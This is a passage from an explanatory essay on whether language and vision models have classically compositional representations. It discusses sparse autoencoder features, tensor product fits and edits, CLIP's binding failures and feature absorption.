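However, being an addend is not enough to make something a constituent, because we can write any vector as a sum in endlessly many ways. The vector (3, 3, 2) was the sum of the vectors for cats, chase and dogs, but it is also (1, 1, 1) plus (2, 2, 1). *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* uses printed words to illustrate the problem. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical. We could reuse them to rebuild different words,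 but they would not be parts of the words' meanings.

One way of dividing a vector into addends matters more than the others if later parts of the model respond to those addends. Suppose a later unit multiplies the vector's three entries by 0.4, −0.2 and 0.2 and adds the results. Its output is 1 for the cats vector and 0 for each of the other two, so its output for the whole sentence is 1, and this falls to 0 if we subtract cats. Similarly, a cart on an east–west track responds only to the eastward component of a diagonal wind, even though there is no separate eastward wind. An addend can therefore make a causal difference without being a separate object. This answers Fodor and McLaughlin's objection for features, but a feature that affects nothing later in the model would be only an arbitrary part of the vector.

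This test for presence is quite lenient. The subject of a tensor product also passes it, since a fixed multiplication extracts the subject whatever the object is. If presence depends on effects on later processing, a sparse feature and a hidden constituent differ mostly in how much work it takes to read them.

Lormand would not accept the test, because he thinks syntactic parts must occupy different places or times. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Davies, in which a drinks machine accepts four kinds of coin. Round coins produce coffee and square ones tea, while red coins add milk and blue ones don't. Davies would say that a coin's state has two syntactic parts, one for the drink and one for the milk. Lormand disagrees because a coin's shape and colour are in the same place.

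Features in an activation vector are like the coin's properties because their directions usually spread over the same entries. They would therefore fail Lormand's standard, even though each feature has its own unit in the SAE. Just as a coin can't be round twice, a feature can't occur twice in the same activation vector.

Even if features count as present, they lack a structural position. Chalmers's 1993 paper helps explain why. He objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against connectionist networks would also rule out a network that implements a Turing machine, which everyone agrees can have structured representations. He traced the error to the assumption that each concept is "anchored" to one location. Anchored concepts can combine only as a sum, which loses their arrangement. On a Turing machine's tape, by contrast, a symbol can appear on different squares, and its location can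 help determine its role.

An ideal sparse feature is anchored in this sense, because its fixed direction always represents the same concept and nothing else. Researchers value such features because they are easy to interpret. Chalmers was defending neural networks, but his argument implies that a sum of these features has no syntax.

One way around this is to use role-specific features, which represent a concept by different directions in different roles. Chalmers noted that even single units could be movable in this way. Another is that an ordinary cats feature can be active at different tokens, so its position in the text can vary even though its direction is fixed. Within a single vector, ordinary features have the opposite problem from Chalmers's codes, as the table shows.

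| Representation of a sentence | Are the parts present? | Is the arrangement recoverable? |
|---|---|---|
| Printed words | Yes | Yes |
| A number like 1944 | No | Yes |
| Chalmers's 13-unit code | No fixed pattern for each word | Yes |
| Ordinary features in one vector | Yes, if the model responds to them | No |

Adopting van Gelder's standard doesn't help with the last row. He doesn't require an expression to contain its parts, but he does require its structure to indicate how they are related, so recovering "cats", "chase" and "dogs" is not enough without also recovering who chases whom. He also thinks the structure must be accessible to the system itself. An SAE is a researcher's tool, so the fact that it can decompose a vector does not show that the model can.

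### Judging a system by what it does

Another objection is that the classical standard should not depend on how a system stores its concepts. Lovering and Pavlick, in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), argue that whether a network has symbolic concepts depends on what it does and why.

Behaviour can provide evidence about structure. Russin and colleagues describe a toy language, from the philosopher Gareth Evans, with ten names and ten predicates. One speaker knows the meanings of the twenty words, and another has memorised the meanings of all 100 sentences. They understand the same sentences, but we can tell them apart by teaching each one a sentence with a new name, such as Fz. Only the first speaker should then understand Gz and Hz. Chalmers did not give his network this kind of test, since all the words had appeared in its training.

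Lovering and Pavlick tested five image-recognition networks on pictures from 18 invented categories. Each category combined a layout, a shape and a type of outline. For example, a "dax" consisted of ovals in a horizontal arrangement with clean edges. The researchers derived four tests from Fodor's later work on concepts:

- The network should label pictures by the right visual properties. The networks labelled about 98 per cent correctly, although they did worse when colour was a misleading clue.
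- A detector for a property such as "vertical" should work in unfamiliar combinations. Detectors trained on only one category per property were right about 75 per cent of the time, and training on more categories improved this.
- Erasing one property from the internal state should leave the others detectable. The networks largely passed.
- Erasing a property should also stop the network from telling apart categories that differ only in that property. All five networks failed, with accuracy far above chance.

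Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may represent each combination as a separate symbol and use that symbol to choose the label. This would resemble Fodor and Pylyshyn's "A&B" node, which works without any part that means A. However, the method for erasing a property removed only its most prominent linear direction, so it may have left some information about it behind. Erasing more directions damaged all the properties. For this reason, Lovering and Pavlick treat their experiments as tests of the network together with the researchers' tools. If an SAE provided the detectors and the means of erasing properties, a failure could come from the dictionary or the network.

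Lovering and Pavlick's proposal concedes a lot to the classicist. Three of their four tests examine or alter internal states, and the one that the networks failed is based on Fodor's requirement that concepts act as causes. But they drop any requirement about the form in which the network stores its concepts, and their tests are too weak to establish syntax. A dax is oval, horizontal and clean-edged in no particular order, so an unordered set of features could pass all four tests. They acknowledge that they did not test combinations in which the order of the parts matters.

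### Whether features are parts of meanings

Classical constituents have meanings of their own, but some philosophers, called holists, hold that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit holism, because they place words with similar meanings near one another. SAEs seem to support a different view, because if the vector for "king" is a sum of features for masculine, royal and leader, the word's meaning might come from those features instead of its neighbours. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* calls this the feature composition view and argues against it.

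One of its examples is the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. In a small dictionary, four features contribute noticeably: one for forms of "grow", one for the ending "-ing", one that seems to predict words like "myself", and one for verbs involving the body. The "grow" feature contributes the most, and it is hardly more basic than the word itself. A sample of features from the language model Gemma 2 includes ones for roofing materials, air conditioning and a programming keyword, which are also unlikely building blocks for other meanings. The problem is worse in larger dictionaries, because when features far outnumber words, training does little to favor a small set of basic meanings.

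Another objection is Fodor's argument that most words cannot be defined in terms of simpler meanings. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, that something else should be a possible meaning by itself, but it is hard to think of one that doesn't already include being coloured. If features are graded, it is also unclear what "king" would mean with the royal feature at half strength.

There is little evidence from actual dictionaries. The paper uses "growing" because it activates unusually few features, and the dictionary comes from a one-layer model. But the conclusion is consistent with what we know about SAE training, which favours specific features whenever they make the code sparser.

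The paper concludes that features are meaningful units, as words are, and belong in the same network of similarities. A difficulty is that such a network needs separate points, but there are infinitely many directions between any two features. The reply is that most of these directions mean nothing, since we would not expect to find, for example, a meaning halfway between salt and air conditioning.

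Holism is compatible with much of the classical standard. Classicists need sentences to have parts, but they don't need words to, and Fodor thought most words have none. So a holist can accept that "cats" is a constituent of "cats chase dogs" and disagree only about where its meaning comes from. The remaining conflict is over the stability of meaning, because Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that holists have no good account of when two meanings are similar. The paper's answer is that a word's meanings in two models are similar to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both. This makes sameness of meaning a matter of degree, which a classicist could accept, since Fodor and Pylyshyn required only that a word contribute approximately the same meaning each time.

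## Whether roles and fillers recombine freely

A model could represent cats as the subject of a sentence with a single unit, or by joining a vector for "cats" to a vector for "subject". Either method lets it distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", so we can't infer which one it uses from correct answers about familiar sentences. If the model joins parts, a researcher can estimate the "cats" vector from sentences where cats are the object and the "subject" vector from sentences with other subjects, then calculate cats-as-subject without having observed it. If the model uses a single unit, the vectors for other pairs don't determine the one for cats-as-subject.

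McCoy and colleagues use this difference as their main test, after checking whether TPRs describe the vectors of neural networks at all.

### Fitting a formula to a network

Their method, DISCOVER, fits a TPR to the vectors of a trained network. For each input, the researchers supply a list of fillers with their roles. Training then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors and the linear transformation that resizes the result, until the resulting vector is as close as possible to the network's own. Finally, the researchers replace the network's vector with this approximation and run the rest of the network. The approximation accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the network still produces exactly the right output.

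The simplest networks in the study handle lists of up to six letters. One of them reverses a list, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. Its encoder turns the list into a single vector, and its decoder produces the output from that vector. The fillers are presumably the letters, but the roles could be any of several kinds of position. The table shows the options for M in Q M Z C.

| Role scheme | Role of M | Number of roles |
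|---|---|---|
| From the left | second | 6 |
| From the right | third from last | 6 |
| From both ends | second and third from last | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| No positions | present | 1 |

Ten copies of a recurrent network all had approximation accuracies of at least 99.98 per cent with roles that count from both ends. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left worked badly, which makes sense for a network that has to begin with the last letter. McCoy and colleagues also tested three other kinds of network and two other tasks, copying a list and interleaving it (taking letters alternately from the start and the end). Counting from both ends gave an average accuracy above 99 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 97.3 per cent in the other.

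A fit this good is not automatic. In a TPR with roles counted from the left, replacing Q with V in first place must change the vector by the same amount whatever letters follow, and most functions that a network could compute don't have this property. Having more roles didn't guarantee a good fit either, since the neighbour scheme has more than the two-ended scheme but always did worse. The scheme without positions fitted badly on all three tasks, but it did much better on networks that had learned to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

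### Seven language models and six tasks

A language model has no decoder that works from a single vector, so McCoy and colleagues trained one. They took the vectors at the full stop from seven models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b, and trained a small transformer to write out the preceding list or sentence from each vector. The decoder was right every time for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It was typically right more than 85 per cent of the time for lists of three to five nouns, and more than half the time for sentences with varied syntax, where a single wrong word counted as a failure.

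The researchers then gave the reader vectors from a fitted tensor product representation (TPR). When the TPR used only the roles subject, verb and object, the reader still got every simple sentence right. On lists, it did about as well as with the original vectors. For the longer sentences, roles based on a word's position counted from both ends fitted better than grammatical roles.

The reader isn't part of the language model, so these results show how the vectors encode the information but not whether the model uses it in that form. To test whether it does, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20b six tasks: arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 * 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. They replaced the model's vectors for the varying part of the input, at every token and in all 25 layers, with vectors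 from fitted TPRs, so GPT-OSS had to answer from the replacements.

The most successful role scheme assumed that each token's vector contains that token and all the earlier ones. Each role specified both the word's own place and the place of the token whose vector contains it. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "poet" contains "spy" in the role of a subject noun as represented at an object noun. With this scheme, the largest drop in accuracy from the replacements was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes that allowed each vector only its own token did worse. So although a transformer has a separate vector for every token, each vector seems to contain several bound role-filler pairs.

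This scheme usually had more roles than its rivals, so its fit had more adjustable parameters. In the Python task, it had 3,771 roles, against 1,329 for the scheme that counted from both ends. But it also did better on syllogisms, where it had slightly fewer roles.

A more serious limit is that a program written by the researchers supplies the formula with a correct analysis of each input. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a successful fit shows that the formula includes everything the network needs, but not that the network's vectors include everything in the formula. For instance, a formula that counts positions from both ends would also fit a network that counts only from the left.

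### Editing one filler or one role

If a vector is a sum of bound pairs, it should be possible to change one pair and leave the rest alone. To turn the list Q M Z into Q M U, one subtracts the fitted vector for Z in third place and adds the one for U in third place:

$$h' = h(\text{Q M Z}) - v(\text{Z, third}) + v(\text{U, third})$$

Here h is the network's own vector, and v is what the fitted TPR contributes for one pair. The edit may change every entry of h, because it doesn't assume that any single entry stands for the third letter.

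These edits worked almost perfectly in the letter networks. For the full-stop vectors, the reader was about as accurate on edited vectors as on unedited ones. In GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the average success rate was 90.3 per cent. The table lists some of the types.

| Edit in GPT-OSS | Success |
|---|---|
| Change 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 * −4, so that the answer changes from −14 to −34 | 97.8% |
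| Change which Python function the program calls | 95% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

The first two edits change a filler and the other four change roles. Most of these examples are above the average, so some of the other types must have worked less well.

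The fitted vectors encode each word in the vectors of all later tokens, so a full edit has to change all of those vectors. McCoy and colleagues also tried changing only the vectors at the words being edited. This worked almost as well for changing a filler but much less well for changing a role. The model thus seems to rely mainly on a word's own vector for its identity, while information about the word's place in the structure is spread over the tokens that follow.

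However, none of these edits requires a role and a filler to be separate parts. Moving "polite" from the object to the subject means subtracting one vector and adding another, and that would work equally well if polite-as-object-adjective and polite-as-subject-adjective were unrelated units.

The same is true of the additive analogies that Zhang and McCoy found in sentence vectors. In ModernBERT, replacing one subject with another moves the vector in nearly the same direction regardless of the rest of the sentence, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 (1 means exactly the same direction). We would expect this of any sum with one term per role, whether or not the terms have parts.

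### Predicting pairs that the fit has not seen

To separate the two possibilities, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out of the fitting and checked whether the fitted TPR could predict them. For the letter networks, they left out every list with A in first place, B in second, or so on up to F in sixth, and did the same for places counted from the right. The networks had trained on all these combinations, so the test examines how a network represents pairs seen in training, not whether it can handle new ones.

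The prediction is possible because a TPR treats all fillers in a role alike. Suppose the filler vector for cats equals the one for dogs plus twice the one for birds. Then the same relation holds in every role r:

$$v(\text{cats}, r) = v(\text{dogs}, r) + 2\,v(\text{birds}, r)$$

A fit can learn how "cats", "dogs" and "birds" are related from sentences in which they are objects, then use that relation to calculate cats-as-subject from dogs-as-subject and birds-as-subject. If the units were unrelated, there would be no relation to learn.

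Even with unrelated units, some answers would be right by luck. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the fit has never seen A, C and D in those places. It can place M, Q and W correctly, which leaves three letters for three gaps. There are 3! = 6 ways to fill them, and only one is right. For n unseen pairs, the best possible accuracy without systematic binding is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n!}$$

The baseline is 50 per cent for two unseen pairs, about 4 per cent for four, and less than 1 per cent for five. It is demanding because it assumes that the only uncertainty is which missing letter goes where.

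McCoy and colleagues checked the test on two networks whose structure they knew. One network's encoder was a TPR with random vectors, and the other's used an unrelated random vector for every role-filler pair. Both learned to copy lists with more than 99 per cent accuracy. DISCOVER also fitted both well when its training data included every pair, so a good fit alone is not evidence of binding. On unseen pairs, it still worked for the TPR network but failed completely for the other.

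Most of the trained networks behaved like the TPR network:

- Among the letter networks, eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task were well above the baseline on average when several pairs were missing, although some results varied a lot between repeats. The exception was the standard transformer trained to interleave lists.
- For the full-stop vectors, all seven language models were substantially above the baseline in their middle layers, both for five-noun lists and for sentences with two clauses. In some models, the first layer was at or below it.
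- In GPT-OSS, five of the six tasks were substantially above the baseline, and arithmetic was not.

The arithmetic failure is hard to interpret. On the examples that McCoy and colleagues used to tune the method, the fit got 43 per cent of the answers right with two unseen pairs, slightly below the 50 per cent baseline. GPT-OSS may represent numbers in a way that a TPR doesn't capture. But the fit was also based on a smaller share of the fillers, because three of the ten digits were missing from each place in the expression, compared with ten of the 80 nouns for the two-clause sentences.

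The successes depend partly on an extra penalty in the fitting. With five unseen pairs, fits to the full-stop vectors of three models scored 0 per cent without the penalty and 86 to 90 per cent with it. The penalty matters because a TPR with enough dimensions can act as a lookup table. If there are 300 nouns and each noun vector has 300 entries, no noun has to be a combination of the others, and the fit can give every pair an arbitrary vector. The penalty pushes the fit towards fewer dimensions, so the words have to share them.

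If the network represented the unseen pairs as unrelated units, a smaller TPR would still mispredict them, which suggests that the penalty reveals the structure instead of creating it. McCoy and colleagues also tuned the strength of the penalty on unseen pairs that were not in the final test. However, the dependence on the penalty shows that a formula can match every familiar sentence without identifying the parts that the network reuses.

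So most of these networks do not represent cats-as-subject only as an independent unit. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether a network has such units as well as systematic binding, as it might for very common phrases.

### What the fit leaves open

For the test on unseen pairs, McCoy and colleagues mostly used inputs with a single fixed shape. In the passive and present-tense tasks, every sentence had six nouns in fixed places, because the subject and the object each came with a prepositional phrase and a relative clause, as in "the librarian behind the painter who advised the reporter". They sensibly kept the shape fixed because, if sentences varied, a noun withheld from the subject role might still appear at the same place in the word order in some other role, which could give the fit information about the withheld pair. But as with Zhang and McCoy's template, this makes "subject" and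 "second word" the same role. The test therefore shows that words recombine with places in a template, but not that those places are grammatical roles.

The experimenter also has to propose the roles. This is easy for a list or a sentence about spies and poets, but nobody has a complete set of roles for ordinary text. Soulos and colleagues published a version in 2020 that learns the roles, but McCoy and colleagues used the supervised version to study how networks represent known structures rather than to find out which structures those networks represent.

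A good fit also doesn't show how a network arrives at its vectors. Transformers don't usually compute tensor products, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that these do. Several other proposals for binding vectors, such as Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, are special cases of a linearly transformed TPR. DISCOVER would fit a network that used any of them, so a good fit doesn't identify which one the network uses.

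### Approximately symbolic

McCoy and colleagues conclude that neural networks are approximately but not exactly symbolic. They call this position limitivism, after a 1988 proposal by Smolensky. It lies between Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that a successful network must implement a symbol system and the view that neural networks make symbols unnecessary in theories of thought.

One piece of evidence is that the edits in GPT-OSS succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time. The researchers argue that the rate should be closer to 100 per cent if the model processed its internal symbols exactly as a classical machine does. But an edit can also fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or because the formula fitted imperfectly, so the 9.7-point shortfall does not measure how far GPT-OSS is from a symbol system.

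The reader that reconstructs sentences from full-stop vectors was trained only on a model's own vectors, yet it was more accurate with the TPR's imitations of them. For the longer sentences and the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 71 per cent with the original vectors and 96 per cent with the imitations. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the reader having learned to rely on a TPR structure that the original vectors have only approximately and the imitations have exactly.

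That seems right as far as the reader is concerned. But the formula receives the words of the sentence as input, so it can supply a word that the model's own vector has partly lost. The comparison can't distinguish a blurred symbolic structure from a clear but incomplete one. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the deviations could also help the model combine strict rules with the looser statistical patterns of natural language.

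### Systematic vectors without systematic behaviour

Neural networks often do badly on new combinations, which is puzzling if their representations are as systematic as these results suggest. In a 2020 experiment by Kim and Linzen, networks learned to translate English sentences into representations of their meanings. Networks trained on sentences that used "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object.

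The two findings are compatible because DISCOVER looks for compositional structure in internal states, while Kim and Linzen's experiment is closer to a behavioural test. Russin and colleagues note that one could test the speakers of Evans's toy language by teaching them a new name or, in principle, by looking for such structure in their internal states.

McCoy and colleagues use word vectors to explain how the results could differ. Word2vec learns a vector for each word, and its vectors fit analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". But word2vec is only a lookup table. Training moves each word's vector to a suitable place separately, and nothing in the program requires related words to have related vectors. If "queen" never occurred in the training text, its vector would never move to the place the analogy predicts, even though the other vectors would still be systematically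 arranged.

A larger network might similarly develop systematic vectors for the combinations in its training data without having a general procedure for producing the vector of a new one. McCoy and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, since a transformer is much more than a lookup table. If it is correct, passing the test on unseen pairs would not fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, because a network that had learned each combination separately would not explain systematicity, even if its vectors ended up orderly.

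### Colours and shapes in CLIP

The clearest contrary evidence comes from CLIP, a model with one encoder for pictures and another for text. It learned from 400 million captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption similar vectors. Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, tested it on computer-generated pictures of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, each with five possible captions.

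When a picture contained one object, CLIP chose the right caption 92 per cent of the time on the main test set. When it contained two, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, the wrong captions included "red sphere" and "yellow cube", and CLIP's accuracy fell to 31 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Further training on some of the combinations raised accuracy on those to 87 per cent but reduced it to 0.25 per cent on the rest, much worse than guessing.

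Lewis and colleagues also replaced CLIP's text encoder with a model that explicitly binds adjectives and nouns to roles. It scored 81 per cent on single objects but performed at chance on two objects and on spatial relations such as "cube behind sphere". These failures don't show that binding is useless, because the image vectors stayed fixed and the new model could succeed only if CLIP's image encoder already represented the combinations in a form the text model could match.

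Koishigarina and colleagues (2025) later found, in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, that probes can recover the combinations from CLIP's image vectors and from its text vectors separately. The failure occurs when CLIP compares image vectors with text vectors.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) report in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that CLIP's vector for a scene with two objects is approximately the sum of a vector for each object. Subtracting one object's vector and adding another's produces a vector very close to that of the scene with the new object. But an object's vector is more than the sum of a vector for its colour and a vector for its shape. When they subtracted the average vectors for the colours and shapes from the image vectors, probes could hardly identify any colour or shape, yet still identified 85 per cent of the objects.

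In a test much like the one on unseen pairs, they then trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, leaving some combinations out of the training. For scenes made up only of the missing combinations, the predicted vectors usually indicated the right colours and the right shapes. But for image vectors, they indicated the right combinations less than 20 per cent of the time, even when the training had included 90 per cent of all combinations. So CLIP's vector for a red cube seems to be close to a separate unit, at least as far as these methods can detect. CLIP is also a real example of a model in which edits to a sum succeed without systematic binding.

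Models of this kind can avoid this problem. Uselis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on artificial scenes and tested them on combinations absent from training, which tested behaviour as well as representation. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them before they could reliably identify new ones. With 2,500 or more, about 30 per cent was usually enough. In the largest setting, with 125,000 objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training increased from 30 to 40 per cent.

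Among these models, the ones with more systematic vectors also behaved more systematically. Uselis and colleagues compared about 500 of them and found that the models that performed best on new objects also had vectors that best fitted a formula that multiplies the vectors for individual properties. A formula that only adds them identified the colours and shapes but not which colour belonged to which shape. In CLIP, even the multiplicative formula recovered the individual properties but almost none of the combinations.

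## Whether a feature keeps its meaning in combination

Fodor and Pylyshyn required each part to make a stable contribution, because recombining parts freely is of little use if their meanings change. Sparse features meet this requirement in a trivial sense, since each one always adds the same direction to the reconstruction. This follows from the design of the SAE and is not evidence about the language model. Features can still vary in when they are active and in how the rest of the model responds to them.

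### Similar labels, different behaviour

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines several features whose descriptions mention coffee. One is active on "coffee" and related terms in any context. Another, described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", is active mainly on words that follow "cup of" or "drank". The descriptions don't show this difference, so someone reading a list of active features could mistake a feature that is active mainly in certain phrases for a general symbol.

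*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes removing features separately and together, and checking whether the separate effects on the model's response add up to the joint effect. They may not, even though the decoder is linear, because later layers can make features reinforce or suppress one another. But a classical symbol can keep its meaning without passing this test. The effect of "not hot" isn't the effect of "not" plus the effect of "hot", although "hot" means the same thing in "not hot" as it does alone.

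A feature's effect on the output can also vary between contexts without its meaning changing. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) distinguishes features that stand for a fixed piece of information from features that support an operation, such as copying. A copying feature might make "cat" more likely in one text and "dog" more likely in another because the texts contain different words to copy, even though it supports the same operation in both.

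### Adding an adjective to a noun

*Beyond a Bag of Features*, by Nikolai Bolik, Lennart Stöpler and Artur Andrzejak, reports the most direct test of stability so far. Because a yellow shovel is still a shovel, they expected the adjective to add features without switching off the noun's. The features active for "yellow shovel" would then be roughly the union of those active for "yellow" and for "shovel".

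They first checked that SAEs can behave this way. They made artificial activation vectors by adding up known directions. Each direction was present in a fifth of the vectors, independently of the others. After training SAEs on these vectors, they compared the active set for the sum of two directions to the union of the active sets for each direction alone. In the basic setup, with vectors of 50 entries and up to 100 directions, the overlap was mostly between 0.8 and 1, where 1 means identical sets. In larger setups, the overlap was poor when the SAE had far fewer features than there were directions, but it improved sharply as the SAE grew. So SAEs can preserve the parts of a combination, at least when the parts are independent.

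For the main experiment, Bolik and colleagues built 200 chains of phrases. Each chain starts with a noun and adds up to five compatible adjectives, one at a time, inside the sentence "This is a …". They ran the sentences through eight language models, including five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and recorded the features active at the noun. Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the features active for the bare noun were off for the longer phrase. The losses were greater in deeper layers, where a single adjective switched off about half. Going from one adjective to five increased the share of features lost by roughly 20 percentage points, and the first adjective usually caused the largest change.

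This is a large effect, but some of it could occur even if the model had a perfectly stable symbol for shovels. Some features active at "shovel" are not about shovels. A feature for words that come straight after "a" should switch off when "yellow" comes in between. Other features may represent what the model expects about the object. A yellow shovel is more likely to be a child's beach toy, so a feature for clearing snow could switch off without any change in the meaning of "shovel". The measure also counts weakly and strongly active features equally. And in SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active, such as the ones for GPT-2 Small, any new feature must replace an old one. A comparison with sentences that only reword the context, such as "Here is a shovel", would help show how much of the loss comes from the adjective's meaning.

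The union test is also stricter than compositional semantics, which doesn't require the representation of a whole to include those of its parts. If "yellow" predictably replaced some of the noun's features with others, the result could be compositional in van Gelder's functional sense. It would fail only the requirement that constituents be present whenever the whole is. One could test the looser standard by trying to predict which features are active for a new phrase from other phrases with the same words, much as McCoy and colleagues predicted pairs that were not used in their fit.

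### Where the lost features had been

Many of the lost features had been active at earlier layers in the same run. Bolik and colleagues took the SAE from the layer where a feature was missing and applied it to the vectors at earlier layers. In the smallest Gemma model, about 60 per cent of the features lost in the middle layers had been active before, usually at the noun. The share was lower for features lost in early and late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B the share was around 40 per cent, and in Mistral 7B it was around 80 per cent. These are rough estimates, since an SAE trained on one layer may not work as well on another.

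The model may therefore have used the noun's features before they became inactive, as a classical program can read a symbol and later erase it. If we treat the vector at a single layer as the representation of the phrase, a feature that is no longer active there is not a constituent. If we treat the entire run as the representation, the feature may be one. But earlier use can't explain the absence of features that were never active during the run.

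Bolik and colleagues also examined the number that the encoder computes for each feature before setting low values to zero. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80 per cent of the lost features that had been active earlier had values near zero at the noun, and few had strongly negative values. The noun's vector mostly no longer pointed in the feature's encoder direction, but it did not point the opposite way. In Mistral 7B, almost all such features had strongly negative values, so the losses may not have the same cause in every model.

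### Interference

One possible cause is that feature directions are only nearly perpendicular. Suppose the encoder measures how far a vector points in the shovel direction and ignores any value below 0.5. "Shovel" alone scores 1. If "yellow" adds other directions with a total strength of 6, and each unit lowers the shovel score by 0.1, the score falls to 0.4 and the feature switches off. The model has added as much of the shovel direction as before, but the SAE no longer detects it. This would be a fault in the SAE, unless the later layers of the model are as sensitive to the interference.

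Bolik and colleagues tested whether interference could explain the losses by adding random combinations of up to 2,000 feature directions to the noun's vector. In the Gemma models, adding positive amounts sometimes switched off as many features as real adjectives did, but mainly in early and middle layers, whereas the real losses grew with depth. In GPT-2 Small, Llama and Mistral, both positive and negative amounts caused heavy losses, although real adjectives caused similar losses in all the models. Bolik and colleagues conclude that interference may contribute to the losses but does not fully explain them. The random additions only crudely imitated an adjective, because they were as large as the original vector and involved many unrelated features.

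### Absorption

A specific feature may also activate in place of a general one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this with spelling in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B, one feature is active on most tokens that start with "s", so it looks like a symbol for that property. But it is inactive on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead.

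The model can still identify the first letter of "short", using information from the feature for the word. That feature's direction contains a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the feature is about five times as strong on "short", so the two features contribute similar amounts. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" feature, the model became much less likely to give the right first letter. If they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, switching the feature off had no significant effect.

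SAE training favours this arrangement whenever one concept implies another, because one combined feature needs less activation than two. It favoured the diagonal direction in the earlier two-entry example for the same reason. Since "short" always starts with "s", a combined feature can represent both facts without error, and the SAE can leave the general "starts with s" feature off.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known directions. When the four occurred independently, an SAE recovered each one perfectly. When the second occurred only together with the first, the SAE's first feature was active only when the second direction was absent, and its second feature pointed along the sum of the two directions. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on real language models, including hundreds of public SAEs, and it was more common in larger and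 sparser dictionaries.

An absorbed feature clearly fails the classical standard, since "starts with S" contributes its meaning to "sun" but nothing to "short". However, Chanin and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise first letters, and the "s" probe recognised "short" even though it had not been trained on that word. The model therefore seems to represent the property in much the same way for "short" as for other words, and the exception is in the SAE's description of the model.

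Absorption could explain some of the features lost in the adjective experiment, for example if a feature for garden tools replaced one for tools in general. Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause. Their Gemma SAEs use the Matryoshka design, which trains dictionaries of several sizes together to preserve general features, yet the losses were similar to those with other designs. But they used those designs on different language models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the SAE design from that of the model.

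### Features for frequent combinations

Absorption requires one concept to imply another, but SAEs can also merge independent concepts. A toy experiment showed this with two pairs of alternatives, which we can think of as square or circle and blue or red. A small network learned to compress these four concepts into two-dimensional vectors, and placed the alternatives in each pair opposite each other. Square is then (1, 0), circle (−1, 0), blue (0, 1) and red (0, −1), and a blue square at full strength is (1, 1). The researchers trained SAEs with four features on such vectors to see whether the SAEs would find the four original concepts or the four combinations.

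The sparsity penalty depends on how the data vary. The table shows the average total activation for each kind of dictionary, assuming strengths range evenly from 0 to 1 and both dictionaries reconstruct the vectors exactly.

| Data | One feature per concept | One feature per combination |
|---|---|---|
| A colour and a shape of equal strength | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| A colour and a shape of independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
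| Only a colour or only a shape in three quarters of cases | 0.63 | 0.77 |

In the first two cases, the combinations have a lower penalty, and the SAEs learned them far more often than the original concepts. The second case is more surprising, because a blue square often needs two combination features. For example, (1, 0.5) is mostly blue square with some red square. In the third case, the original concepts have a lower penalty, and more of the SAEs learned them. But many still didn't, so training can produce combination features even when the original concepts have a lower penalty.

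The SAEs were not obviously wrong in the first two cases. Every vector contained one colour and one shape, so nothing in the data identified blue and square as the real parts. Because an SAE has no access to the experimenters' labels, it can learn blue as a separate item only from data in which blue varies independently of shape, and even that was not enough in the second case.

A dictionary trained on real text may contain a feature for "red wine" that shares nothing with its feature for "red". If adding "red" to "wine" activates this feature and switches off the ordinary wine feature, the set of active features changes even though the activation vector may still be a sum of the same two parts. We would then have to look inside the "red wine" feature to find those parts.

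### Taking features apart

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the feature directions of another. The original SAE had 49,152 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small. The second had 2,304 and used about four, on average, to reconstruct each direction. For example, the feature for Albert Einstein decomposed into features for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

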